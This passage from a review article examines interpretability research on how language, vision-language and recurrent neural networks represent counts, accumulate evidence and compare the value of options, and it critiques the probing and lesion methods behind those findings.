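Gemma-4 31B, a larger model, found all five records in each of the 30 short texts even without reasoning.

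Accuracy with pictures also varies widely. Fu, Li and colleagues (*Numerosity VLM*, 2026) asked seven open models to pick the number of objects from twelve options between 1 and 100. The best model, Qwen3-VL 8B, was right 84.0% of the time and the worst 15.6%, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Those options were mostly far apart. Che, Xue and colleagues (*Counting Circuits*, 2026) asked the same Qwen model for the exact number of black dots in pictures with up to ten dots, and it was right for 73.2% of them.

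### Count directions and digit outputs

Garcia's *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) makes the most explicit case for the readout account. The main experiments use the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B and short artificial passages that mention cats and other animals. Probes recovered the number of cats with an *R*² of up to 0.997. In a related test with counts from one to nine, Garcia restricted the model's answers to those nine digits, and it chose correctly 13.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

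The proposed explanation is geometric. A language model's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a score, using a separate row of weights for each token. The score for digit *k* is

score(*k*) = **w**ₖ · **h**

where **h** is the list of final activations at the end of the prompt and **w**ₖ is the row for that digit. Suppose a probe reads the count along some direction **c**. If **w**ₖ is perpendicular to **c**, moving **h** along **c** changes the count that the probe reads but leaves the digit's score exactly as it was.

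Garcia found that the cosine between count directions and rows for number tokens averaged at most 0.032 at any layer, where 0 means perpendicular. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have an average cosine of about 0.012, ignoring sign. A probe for the token the model was about to produce had a cosine of 0.115.

However, the angles are similar when the model counts well. On 540 prompts with varied everyday wording, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time, and the average cosine was 0.015. The angle therefore doesn't distinguish success from failure. Many of these count directions come from early layers, and later layers can rotate a direction before it reaches the output step.

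Garcia also tried two repairs. One retrained only the rows for the nine digits, which contain 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 weights. The other left the output step unchanged and added small trainable adjustments to the attention weights in all 36 layers, about 7.67 million parameters in total.

| Qwen3-8B | Choosing among nine digits | Choosing among all tokens | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
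| Digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention adjusted | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

(The 60.3% comes from a version with a different training target, and the 83.1% covers a mixture of counting and addition.)

Retrained digit rows can extract a good deal of information about number from the activations, even where the unchanged model gives the wrong number. Their accuracy was 100% for a count of two but only 30.6% for seven. Retraining also did not help when the model wrote freely, because it began with other words and never got to a digit. Garcia therefore treats retraining as a way to diagnose the problem and recommends adjusting attention to fix it.

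The attention repair may have improved the count itself as well as how it reaches the output. After the repair, a probe on the last layer was more accurate, with *R*² rising from 0.974 to 0.998. For counts from one to nine, that cuts the typical error from about 0.4 to about 0.1. In a single-run comparison, adjusting only the MLPs gave 96.0% accuracy in free writing, against 63.5% for the attention repair. Retraining one part of a model can fix a fault that arose in another, so the success of the attention repair doesn't show that only the route to the output was at fault.

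Timing also explains some of the original failure. In a chat format, Qwen3-8B's first token was the correct digit in only 22% of cases, although 91% of its finished answers were right. The first token was usually the marker that opens its reasoning, so the model did not need to have the digit ready yet.

### Different models, different wrong numbers

If counting failed for one general reason, models should make similar mistakes. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on the same 1,300 prompts, each with a list of 3 to 15 items in brackets. The items were common words, rare words, foreign words or random strings.

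Qwen2.5 32B tended to replace odd numbers with even ones. With common words, it counted every list of ten items correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered "12". Llama 3.1 70B's errors were almost always undercounts. OLMo 2 32B favoured a few mid-range numbers. All seven models did better with random strings than with common words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against the popular idea that models miscount because their input splits words into fragments, although random strings are also easier to tell apart.

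Ait Hou and colleagues then trained probes on a separate set of 520 lists of common words. The probes read the last layer just before the answer.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy when the model is right | Probe's accuracy when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2% | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 40.2% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
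| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.5% | 95.3% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70.4% | 95.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.7% | 97.0% | 86.4% |

When the researchers shuffled the labels, the probes were right only about 7% of the time, so these results aren't luck. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the activations still contain the count and that the model fails late, when it produces its answer.

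The last two columns could also mean that the probe reads something the model doesn't use to answer. If a model took its answer from the quantity the probe reads, the probe should be much less accurate when the model is wrong. For R1-Distill the difference is half a percentage point. A difference this small would also be expected if the count were lost between the probed point and the output.

The Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so every answer from 10 to 15 starts with "1", and the choice between "11" and "12" comes one token later. At the point where the probe reads the activations, the model only has to choose the first digit. When the researchers supplied the "1" for a list of eleven items, Qwen2.5 32B gave "2" a probability of 0.885 and "1" a probability of 0.111, so the error appears one step after the probe found the right number.

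The success of an attempted repair also depended on the model. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, which reverses its contribution at half strength. This corrected 20% of the odd-number errors in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. In Qwen2.5 32B, it also made 182 correct answers wrong while correcting 84 wrong ones. Asking the model to list the items before giving the number worked far better, raising accuracy to between 97% and 100% in the three models tested this way.

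### A late layer that favours one answer

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, looked for where in a model the wrong number arises. The models had to count how often "apple" appeared in a list that repeated the word ten times. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

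Venkatesh tracked the answer through the network with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output step to the activations of an earlier layer. In each of the three failing models, one MLP about 85% to 93% of the way through the network set the wrong answer. Probes read the right count at those depths with an *R*² of at least 0.95, so Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites a correct count.

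The evidence that an MLP overwrites a usable count is much stronger for Llama 3.2 3B than for the 1B model. In the 1B model, the leading number before the MLP acted was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the lens doesn't show a correct count at that point. Setting the MLP's output to zero never produced the right answer either. In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average from lists of ten different words. The model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, whereas the unchanged model answers 14 from ten apples onwards. The new answers are all within one of the true count, which is good evidence that the rest of the network had a usable estimate.

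Separators also affect the answer. With commas between the words, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered correctly, but the 1B Llama did not. Venkatesh also cites Datta and colleagues (2026), who reported a similar pattern in counting the letters in a word, where early layers of Llama and Qwen models hold the right count and later layers suppress it.

### Which letters the answer depends on

Xue and colleagues came to the question from research on decision-making. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters, A or B, had appeared more often. The ideal method is to keep a running difference, adding 1 for each A, subtracting 1 for each B and ignoring any other letter. The sign of the final total gives the answer. In the standard version there were 40 letters and the requested difference was 10%, or 22 of one letter and 18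 of the other.

To find out which letters influenced the answer, the researchers fitted a regression across many trials:

*y* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀*x*₄₀

Here *y* is the model's final preference for A over B, *x*ᵢ is +1, −1 or 0 for the letter at position *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight the model gives that position. A model that counts correctly gives every position the same weight. Unequal weights can reverse the answer. For the series A, A, A, B, B, equal weights of 1 give 3 − 2 = +1, so A wins. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the total is 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2, so B wins.

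When the models answered directly, the weights had a small peak at the first letter, stayed low through the middle and rose steeply at the end. Averaged over the models, these answers were about as accurate as guesses in most conditions. When the same models reasoned in writing after the last letter, the weights became nearly equal and the answers improved. The reasoning also got longer with more letters, as it would if the models went through them one by one.

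Attention at the final step remained concentrated on the first and last letters, so the equal weights don't seem to come from attention spread more evenly across the letters. In a few transcripts the researchers chose as illustrations, the model counted the letters again in writing, and the final step attended partly to the written counts. Xue and colleagues therefore favour the construction account. Practice didn't lead the model to count when it answered directly. Over ten games in one conversation, with feedback on whether each answer was right, its direct answers became more confident and less accurate, and gave more weight to the last letter.

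A direct answer could still depend mainly on the last few letters even if the activations contained an accurate running difference that the model didn't use. Xue and colleagues did not train probes, and they acknowledge that they haven't ruled out the readout account.

### What the probes could be reading

In Garcia's results, the probe's *R*² was already 0.977 at "layer 0", before the model had done much processing, which seems too high to fit the readout account. These probes read the average of the activations at every occurrence of the counted word.

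Garcia doesn't define layer 0. If it meant the input embeddings, the result would be very hard to explain, because Qwen3 adds position information inside its attention step. "Cat" therefore has the same embedding wherever it appears, and averaging twelve identical embeddings gives the same result as averaging three. Layer 0 is most likely the output of the first full layer, after one round of attention. Venkatesh's results for Llama 3.2 1B agree with this. *R*² was −0.17 at the embeddings, no better than guessing, and above 0.99 one layer later.

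One round of attention can supply a rough count. Each mention of "cat" can attend to the earlier ones, which produces a signal that rises from the first mention to the last. If the mentions carry the values 1 to *N*, their average is (*N* + 1)/2, so a probe can get the total by doubling the average and subtracting 1. But the researcher picked out the mentions and averaged them for the probe, while the model has to gather this information itself.

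Further results show that the early signal is a fair estimate of the count, and that two more layers make it much more precise. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the probe's *R*² was 0.960 at layer 0 and 0.993 at layer 2. For counts of one to nine, the typical error therefore falls from about 0.5 to about 0.2. When Garcia forced the model to output the layer 0 probe's estimate, accuracy was 65.6%.

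Prompt length could be a cue in some of these experiments. Garcia's passages came in four lengths for every count, with varying numbers of other animals, so length alone can't explain those results. In Venkatesh's prompts, every extra "apple" makes the prompt one word longer, so a probe for length would do just as well as a probe for number. Some of the models themselves may be responding to length. Qwen2.5 3B counts ten apples correctly, but it also answers 10 when one of the ten words is "banana". Ait Hou and colleagues trained their probes on lists of common words, where a longer list also means a longer prompt, and they tested a probe on other kinds of list for only one of the seven models.

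The probes also don't seem to read a general-purpose number. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, its average prediction levelled off at about 9.9 and it never gave the right number. A probe trained on every length except one did much better, with over 70% accuracy on the missing length for 11 to 14 items. A linear probe could fail this way beyond its training range if the code for number followed a curve, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Garcia found that the count directions for everyday wording and for artificial passages had a cosine of only 0.114, so the model represents the count differently in the two cases.

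But the probes sometimes fail. In one test on school maths problems with single-digit answers, Garcia found an *R*² of at most 0.016. The model has to solve these problems in several steps, and the answer isn't in its activations before it starts.

### The same models with and without reasoning

The tasks differ enough to explain part of the disagreement. Garcia's model had to count up to nine mentions of one word in a short passage, while Xue and colleagues' models had to tell 22 from 18 across 40 turns of a conversation. In the first task, an estimate off by half a unit would usually be enough to recover the answer. If errors grow with the count, as they do in animals' estimates, the same kind of estimate would be far less useful in the second.

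Shan and colleagues tested both accounts more directly by probing and altering the same models in both modes. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B held a running index at the end of each record, which a probe could read with an *R*² of 0.910. If texts with one to ten records are equally common, that leaves a typical error of about 0.7, so rounding gives the right index only about half the time. Assigning each activation to the index with the nearest average activation was right 46% of the time. The averages for the ten positions lay along a neat path, but individual activations overlapped heavily.

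Hasani and colleagues (2026) identified internal counters in language models and reported that they could steer counts. Shan and colleagues later shifted activations along the probe's direction, but this did not reliably raise or lower the answer in a test of only ten prompts per model. Other interventions did show that direct answers depend on the records. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 32 attention heads that spread their attention over many records changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for other heads in the same layers.

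When the model reasoned, it listed the records one by one, and its attention moved from each record to the next. The index was now far clearer at each listed item, and the nearest-average method identified it correctly 98% of the time. Shan and colleagues then used lists without written numbers and copied the activations from one item into the item before it. If the activations mark the model's place in the list, the model should then skip a record. Qwen3-8B did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma-4 E4B in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when the researchers copied in an item's own activations. But the copied activations also contained the record's content, so the models might have been continuing from a particular city rather than a particular number.

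The clearest support for the construction account came from erasing information just before the final answer. Setting the activations for the original records to zero left accuracy at 97% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for Gemma-4 E4B. Setting those for the written list to zero reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%, respectively. After reasoning, the answer therefore comes from the list the model wrote, not from any count it formed while reading.

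Each account explains part of the error. As they read, these models form an estimate of the count that is accurate for a few items and imprecise for many. For short lists, the estimate can be more accurate than the answer because a late layer or a bias toward certain numbers distorts the output, as in Llama 3.2 3B. For larger counts, the model often contains no exact number to read out and has to produce one through reasoning.

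### From picture to number word

Vision-language models turn a picture into image tokens, which a language model processes together with the question. Che and colleagues traced the count along this path in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. They made 100 pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of dots, and used activation patching between the two pictures in each pair.

Before layer 15, copying the image tokens reliably changed the answer. After that, their influence fell sharply and the last token of the prompt had more influence, with its strongest effect at layer 23. The logit lens showed the right number among the ten most likely tokens between layers 19 and 26, and ranked first by layers 27 and 28. Information about number therefore moves from the image tokens to the last prompt token around layers 15 to 22.

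Copying all the image tokens in an early layer is equivalent to swapping the pictures, so the early effect doesn't show that those tokens contain a count. They may represent only individual dots, which the model adds up while transferring the information. The method also registers an effect only when the model gives the other picture's number, so it traces successful counts and can't show where a wrong one fails. However, Che and colleagues found that the activations for up to four dots formed separate clusters, while those for larger numbers overlapped, which suggests that precision is already limited before the model answers.

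Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, attribute the error to the last stage, where the model turns a quantity into a number word. They trained a small model to count black stones on a Go board, with up to 49 stones in the pictures and up to 99 characters in text. On pictures, it was perfect up to 49 stones and scored 0% from 50 onwards, often answering 49 or a small number such as 5. Yet a probe recovered the right number for up to 120 stones.

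That probe only predicted whether each point on the board held a black stone, and Pang and colleagues added up the results themselves. It therefore shows that the model could detect the stones, but not that it had counted them. The same applies to their test of Qwen3-VL 32B, which did well with up to about five stones and almost always failed with 15, although the total calculated from the probe's results was off by less than 0.1 on average.

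A comparison task provides better evidence. The small model had to decide whether a picture and a piece of text contained the same number of items. Over much of the range from 50 to 99 items, it was right more than 70% of the time (chance is 50%), although it could not name any of those quantities. It must have represented the amount in some form, but a rough estimate would have been enough for this task. The result supports a failure at the naming stage, but it doesn't show that the model represented the exact number.

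Fu and colleagues also attribute the errors to the language component. Their probes could already distinguish between numbers of objects in early layers of the vision component, and differences in accuracy between models corresponded to differences in the language component. But they trained the probes on dots of constant size and averaged the activations over the whole picture, so the probes could have succeeded by measuring the total area the dots covered.

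Alghisi and colleagues separated finding objects from adding them up. They trained some models to give the number directly and others to write the coordinates of every object first. Training pictures had one to nine objects and test pictures had 10 to 18. For the models that wrote coordinates, the researchers also counted the written points, ignoring the model's final number.

| Model | Direct answer | Answer after writing points | Number of points written |
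|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 30.9% | 19.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.0% | 46.2% | 95.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 30.2% | 72.2% | 92.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 45.5% | 97.3% | 97.9% |

The last column shows that all four models could find the objects, even in numbers not seen in training. Most of Qwen2.5-VL 3B's errors came after that. It wrote the right number of points in 80.2% of cases but gave the right count in only 19.4%. InternVL3.5's accuracy barely dropped at this step. When Alghisi and colleagues replaced each coordinate with an irrelevant token, none of the models did as well on the larger numbers, so having more tokens to work with doesn't explain the gain.

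## Do networks that choose between alternatives track the evidence and value of each?

A count rises by one for every item, whether the item is easy or hard to see. Choosing between alternatives often takes a different kind of total, one that strong evidence moves further than weak evidence. The simplest *accumulator* for two alternatives is

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

where *e*ₜ is the evidence in the latest sample, positive if it favours "right" and negative if it favours "left". The decision-maker answers "right" when *x* reaches a threshold *B*, and "left" when it falls to −*B*. Gold and Shadlen's coin-tosser used a total of this kind, and so would a language model that solved Xue and colleagues' letter game by keeping a running difference.

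*Extrema detection* is a rival strategy in which the decision-maker keeps no running total. It compares each sample with a threshold and answers as soon as one sample is strong enough. For example, the accumulator's threshold might be 3 and the extrema detector's 1.5.

| Sample | Evidence, clip 1 | Running total | Evidence, clip 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | 1.0 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
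| 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | +0.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | +0.9 | 1.5 | +0.7 | 2.4 |
| 4 | +0.2 | 1.7 | +0.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | +1.6 | 3.3 | −1.6 | |

With clip 1, both strategies give the answer "right" at the fifth sample. With clip 2, the accumulator gives "right" at the fourth sample, while the extrema detector gives "left" at the fifth.

### Judging motion from pixels

In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the jittering-dot task that neuroscientists give to monkeys. Seven dots flicker in a small circular window. On each frame, each dot either moves in the true direction (left or right) or reappears in a random place. The probability that a dot moves in the true direction, called the *coherence*, varied from 0% to 100% between trials. At every time step the agent could answer "left", answer "right"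 or wait. It learned only from reward, earning a point for each correct answer.

Each agent received the raw pixels of the last four frames as input. A convolutional layer turned them into 64 numbers, which went into a recurrent layer of 128 LSTM units. Like monkeys, the trained agents answered faster and more accurately when coherence was high. They were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a hand-built model that was built to detect the exact motion but had to answer after a single sample.

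That difference suggests that the agents combined several samples, but an extrema detector, which decides from a single strong sample, can exceed the same limit. Suppose the samples follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 in the true direction and a standard deviation of 1. An agent that answers from the sign of the first sample is right 69% of the time. An extrema detector that waits for a sample beyond 2 or −2 is right 91% of the time, because a sample that strong is about eleven times as likely to point the right way as the wrong way. However, the detector needs almost 14 samples on average.

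Wispinski and colleagues found this in practice when they replaced the recurrent layer with an ordinary one, which left the agents almost no means of keeping a total. The new agents also beat 80.3%, learned faster than the recurrent ones, and had similar patterns of accuracy and response time. Because behaviour couldn't distinguish the two strategies, the researchers looked at the units' activity just before each answer. In the recurrent agents, activity built up gradually, at a rate that depended on coherence. In the non-recurrent agents, the evidence appeared only on the last time step before the answer, as expected if one strong sample triggers the response. Aligning the trials to the moment of the answer matters because units that jump suddenly at a different time on each trial can appear to ramp smoothly when their activity is averaged from the start of the motion.

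This comparison is better evidence of accumulation than the study's headline result that 72.9% of the recurrent units showed accumulation. The researchers measured how much each unit's activity changed between the onset of the dots and the first full step of motion, and tested whether the change depended on coherence. A unit that responded only to the current motion would also pass this test, because its activity would move from a resting level to one that depends on coherence. The 72.9% is therefore the share of units that responded early to motion strength, and some of those may not accumulate anything.

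A linear decoder could also track whether an agent was leaning towards left or right during a trial. The leaning sometimes reversed before the answer, more often on hard trials, and more reversals corrected a mistake than caused one. In another version of the task, agents steered a simulated arm towards one of two targets, and some visibly changed course on the way. These changes also corrected mistakes more often than they caused them, though the statistical evidence was marginal (*p* = 0.048, against 0.00003 for thirteen people on a similar task). Wispinski and colleagues didn't silence or alter any units in a trained agent, so the evidence linking the build-up to the answer comes from timing.

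Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, had earlier found ramping units in networks that received the evidence as numbers, with one input for left and one for right. They also tested whether the size of the total matters as well as its sign. On half the trials, the network could take a sure reward 70% as large as the reward for a correct answer, which was the better choice whenever its chance of being right was below 70%. It took the sure reward more often when the evidence was weak or brief. When it turned the sure reward down, it was right more often than on equally difficult trials where no sure reward was available. Difficulty alone can't explain that difference, so the network's choice must have depended on the particular evidence it received on each trial.

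### Two answers need one dimension, three need two

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network with two streams of evidence and a cue that determined which stream was relevant. They described its decision process as a *line attractor*, a line of states along which activity hardly moves by itself. Evidence pushes the network's state along the line, and the state stays roughly where the evidence left it, so on this account its position is the running total of the evidence.

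Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reanalysed a 100-unit network on this task and replaced the line with a curve that has two stable end points, one for each answer. While evidence arrives, an unstable point lies between them, like the top of a ridge between two valleys. The evidence moves this point to one side of the network's starting state, and the state then moves towards the correct end point. In one case the evidence pushed the state slightly the wrong way along the curve, but the network still reached the right answer because the unstable point had moved further than the state had.

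If this account is right, position on the curve depends on both the total evidence and how long the state has been sliding. However, Marraffa and colleagues worked mainly with constant evidence and treated noise as a small disturbance. Constant evidence reveals the answer immediately, so there is little need to accumulate it. The two accounts would differ most under strong noise, as in the dot task. On either account, a single dimension is enough, and it represents the comparison between the alternatives rather than the evidence for each.

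With three alternatives, a network can likewise keep only the differences in evidence, by arranging the alternatives in a triangle. Suppose it is sorting an article into sport, politics or science, and the evidence for each so far is 5, 3 and 1. Totals of 7, 5 and 3 would give the same answer and the same differences between topics. The network can therefore give each topic an arrow in a plane, with the three arrows 120° apart, and move its state along the matching arrow for each piece of evidence. Equal steps along all three arrows cancel out, so both sets of totals lead to the same point. That point shows how far the evidence for each topic is above or below the average of the three, but not how much evidence there was in total.

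In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), Aitken and colleagues studied recurrent networks trained to classify text. With three competing classes, the networks' states spread over a triangle with one corner for each class, and in general the states for *N* classes occupied *N* − 1 dimensions. The networks tracked the evidence for each class only relative to the others.

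### Choosing between goods

The same question applies to value, because a decision-maker could compare two offers without representing the value of either. Researchers recording from monkeys choosing between juices have found three kinds of neuron in the *orbitofrontal cortex*, a region behind the eyes. The activity of the first kind varies with the value of one offer, the second with the value of the chosen offer, and the third only with which juice the monkey picks.

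Song and colleagues trained two networks together, one to make choices and one to predict the upcoming reward. In the reward-predicting network, roughly 60% of the active units tracked the value of an offer, 20% tracked the value of the chosen option, and 20% tracked the choice itself. But this network only guides learning. Removing it after training doesn't change the first network's choices, so these units play no part in making them.

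*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang, 2026) avoided this problem by using one recurrent network for both jobs. Each of its 256 units could either only raise the activity of the others (*excitatory*) or only lower it (*inhibitory*), as is broadly true of neurons in the brain. About 80% of the units were excitatory. At every step the network output a probability for each possible action and a prediction of future reward.

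The networks chose between goods labelled A to E. Each good had a fixed worth per unit, ρ, and

offer value = ρ × quantity × probability

Suppose ρ, the value per unit, is 2 for good C and 1 for good E. Three units of C with an 80% chance of delivery are worth 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and eight units of E with a 50% chance are worth 1 × 8 × 0.5 = 4.0, so the network should choose C. The network received the quantities and probabilities as inputs but had to learn ρ from the rewards that followed its choices.

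| Task | Offers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | C or E, varying in quantity | Comparing two values |
| Risky | C or E, varying in quantity and probability | Multiplying |
| Bundles | B and C together, or D and E together | Adding values within an offer |
| Ternary | A, C or E | A third option |
| Sequential | C and E one after the other, with a delay | Remembering the first offer |

Battista and colleagues trained 20 networks on all five tasks at once, until each chose the more valuable offer on at least 90% of completed trials. They then inferred the worth of each good from a network's choices, and it closely matched the true ρ. As a group the networks were risk-neutral, although individual networks were slightly risk-averse or risk-seeking.

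All 20 networks contained units for offer value, chosen value and choice. At the peak, about 40% to 50% of units counted as selective. Offer-value units peaked first, then chosen-value units, then choice units, as one would expect if the network works out the values and then compares them.

The sequential task gives the most direct reason to think that a network can represent the value of a single option separately. During the delay, the network has seen only the first offer. To choose well afterwards, its state must hold that offer's value, or the quantity and probability needed to calculate it. In the other tasks, both offers arrive together, so a network could begin comparing them immediately.

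### Where the values come from

To find where the networks compute value, Battista and colleagues set all the recurrent connections to zero, so that each unit responded only to its inputs. The networks could no longer choose, but the units' activity still encoded the values. The networks therefore compute value mostly through the input connections and compare values through the recurrent ones.

Units add up their inputs, so it isn't obvious how they can multiply quantity by probability. If the quantity *q* and the probability *p* are both on a scale from 0 to 1, a unit that computes *q* + *p* − 1, and outputs zero whenever that is negative, gives exactly the right product when either number is 0 or 1. When both are 0.5, it gives 0 instead of 0.25. Several units with different weights and thresholds can together approximate the product more closely. In the networks without recurrent connections,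 the product of quantity and probability explained the main patterns of activity better than their sum did.

(The researchers also built a small model by hand to prove that the method works, but every unit in it weights *q* and *p* equally. Such a model depends only on *q* + *p*, so it can't tell 0.5 × 0.5 from 0.9 × 0.1. The trained networks were free to use unequal weights, though the weights for the quantity and probability of the same good turned out to be highly correlated.)

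The worth of a good seems to be stored in the strength of its input connections. Battista and colleagues trained 50 more networks on the risky task, setting ρ for good C to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The average weight on the input for C's quantity rose with the worth they inferred from the network's choices (*R*² = 0.84). A more direct test would be to scale those weights in a trained network and check whether its preferences shift by the predicted amount.

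### How the values compete

The researchers then sorted the units by what they respond to and averaged the connections between the groups. Excitatory units for choosing C drive inhibitory units for choosing C, which suppress the excitatory units for choosing E. The same holds with C and E swapped. Battista and colleagues call this *competitive recurrent inhibition*, and it turns a small advantage for one option into a clear choice.

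A simplified version has one unit for each offer. At every step, each unit's new activity is 1.5 times its own activity minus half of the other's, or zero if the result is negative.

| Step | Unit for C | Unit for E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 0 |

Each unit's activity starts at the value of its offer. The difference between the two activities then doubles at every step until the losing unit's activity reaches zero. By the end, the activities show little more than which offer won.

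Inhibition of this kind can also explain why some units become less active as a value rises, even though all the inputs to the network are excitatory. When Battista and colleagues silenced every unit whose activity fell as offer value or chosen value rose, the networks made substantially worse choices in all five tasks. In the risky task, silencing either the inhibitory choice units or the excitatory chosen-value units reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing the excitatory choice units.

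These lesions show that many groups of units contribute to good choices, and that inhibitory units are as important as the proposed circuit requires, but they don't show what the units contribute. The researchers compared each lesion with the intact network, and removing the same number of units at random would have been a useful further control. They also didn't replace the activity for one offer value with the activity for another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts, to see whether the choice changes accordingly.

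### What the third dimension holds

With two options, the activity of the 256 units varied mostly along two dimensions, and with three options along three. These counts fit a network that gives each option a dimension for its value, but they also fit one that keeps only the chosen value and the identity of the winner. In the second case, the chosen value takes one dimension, and the identity of the winner takes one more if there are two options or two more if there are three, as in Aitken and colleagues' triangle.

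Battista and colleagues' results at the end of the offer period fit this second reading better. Activity varied most along a direction that followed the chosen value, and next most along one that followed the choice. In tasks with two options, it hardly varied along the third direction. If the network's state depended only on the first two directions, it would have lost the value of the rejected offer by then. For example, an offer of C worth 4.8 against an E worth 4.0 would leave the network in the same state as the same C against an E worth 2.0.

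But this measure of dimensions can easily miss a weak signal. It is the *participation ratio*,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the activity along direction *i*. Two directions with a variance of 1 give exactly 2. Adding a third with a variance of 0.05 raises the ratio only to 2.10, so the value of the rejected offer could survive in a small direction that the analysis leaves out.

Both offer values are represented before the comparison. In the networks without recurrent connections, the two main directions followed the sum and the difference of the offer values. Both values can be recovered exactly from these, because half the sum plus half the difference gives one value, and half the sum minus half the difference gives the other. For offers of 4.8 and 4.0, the sum is 8.8 and the difference is 0.8, so (8.8 + 0.8)/2 = 4.8 and (8.8 − 0.8)/2 = 4.0.

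Some units are also active mainly when there is a third option. Battista and colleagues grouped the units of one network by how much their activity varied in each of five tasks. One group was active in every task, one mainly in the ternary task and one almost only in the sequential task. Silencing either specialised group impaired mainly its own task, while silencing the shared group impaired all five.

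### New offers

Battista and colleagues trained ten networks on a restricted set of offers from the risky task. In each training trial, either both probabilities were 50% and the quantities varied, or both quantities were half of their maximum and the probabilities varied. The networks then chose between offers in which both probabilities and quantities varied. Their accuracy dropped only slightly and their preferences stayed the same. The researchers consider this conclusive evidence that the networks had learned to multiply, because they argue that a rule based on adding would fail.

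An adding rule would do well. If *q* is the quantity offered, scaled so that the largest amount of each good counts as 1, then the true value of an offer is 10*qp*, because the largest amount of either good is worth 10 when delivery is certain. In every training offer, either *p* or *q* is 0.5, so 5(*q* + *p*) − 2.5 equals the true value exactly, and training could not favour multiplying over adding. With the new offers, choosing the larger *q* + *p* still picks the more valuable one about 92% of the time, so an adding network would also show high accuracy with a slight drop.

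A better test would use only offers on which the two rules disagree. For example, 2.5 units of C at 50% are worth 2.5, and 9 units of E at 15% are worth 1.35. Multiplying therefore favours C, but adding gives 1.00 for C and 1.05 for E, which makes E the better offer. This problem does not affect the evidence for multiplication from the networks without recurrent connections, because those networks had trained on the full range of offers.

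### What the designers supplied

The networks didn't have to discover that there were separate options. Each good had its own input for quantity and its own input for probability, and each choice had its own output. A unit with strong connections from C's inputs and weak ones from E's will follow the value of C almost automatically. This is a much easier setting than Wispinski and colleagues' task, where the agents had to extract the evidence from pixels, though there too the designers listed the possible answers. (Whether a network represents options that nobody lists for it is a separate matter.)

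The training also favoured chosen value. The network predicts future reward as a weighted sum of its units' activity, and the expected reward is close to the value of the offer it is about to choose. Training therefore pushes the units towards activity from which a weighted sum can recover the chosen value, so it is unsurprising that chosen value was prominent.

The unit labels also need careful interpretation. A unit counted as selective if a variable explained at least 0.5% of the variation in its activity. With about 5,000 trials, an effect that small is five standard errors from zero, so the accompanying significance test excluded no further units. Each selective unit was then labeled with whichever variable best explained its activity, out of the two offer values, the chosen value and the choice. The sum and difference of the values were not possible labels.

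Suppose one unit adds the two offer values and another subtracts one from the other. If the offer values are independent and spread evenly over the same range, as in the standard task, each label explains the following share of each unit's variation.

| What the unit computes | Either offer value | Chosen value | Choice | Label it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the values | 50% | 75% | 0% | Chosen value |
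| Difference between the values | 50% | 0% | 67% | Choice |

Neither unit is related to the outcome of the decision, although their labels suggest that both are. Battista and colleagues also found sums and differences in the networks that could no longer choose. Both of these units would pass their stricter analysis, which kept only units with at least 50% of their variation explained.

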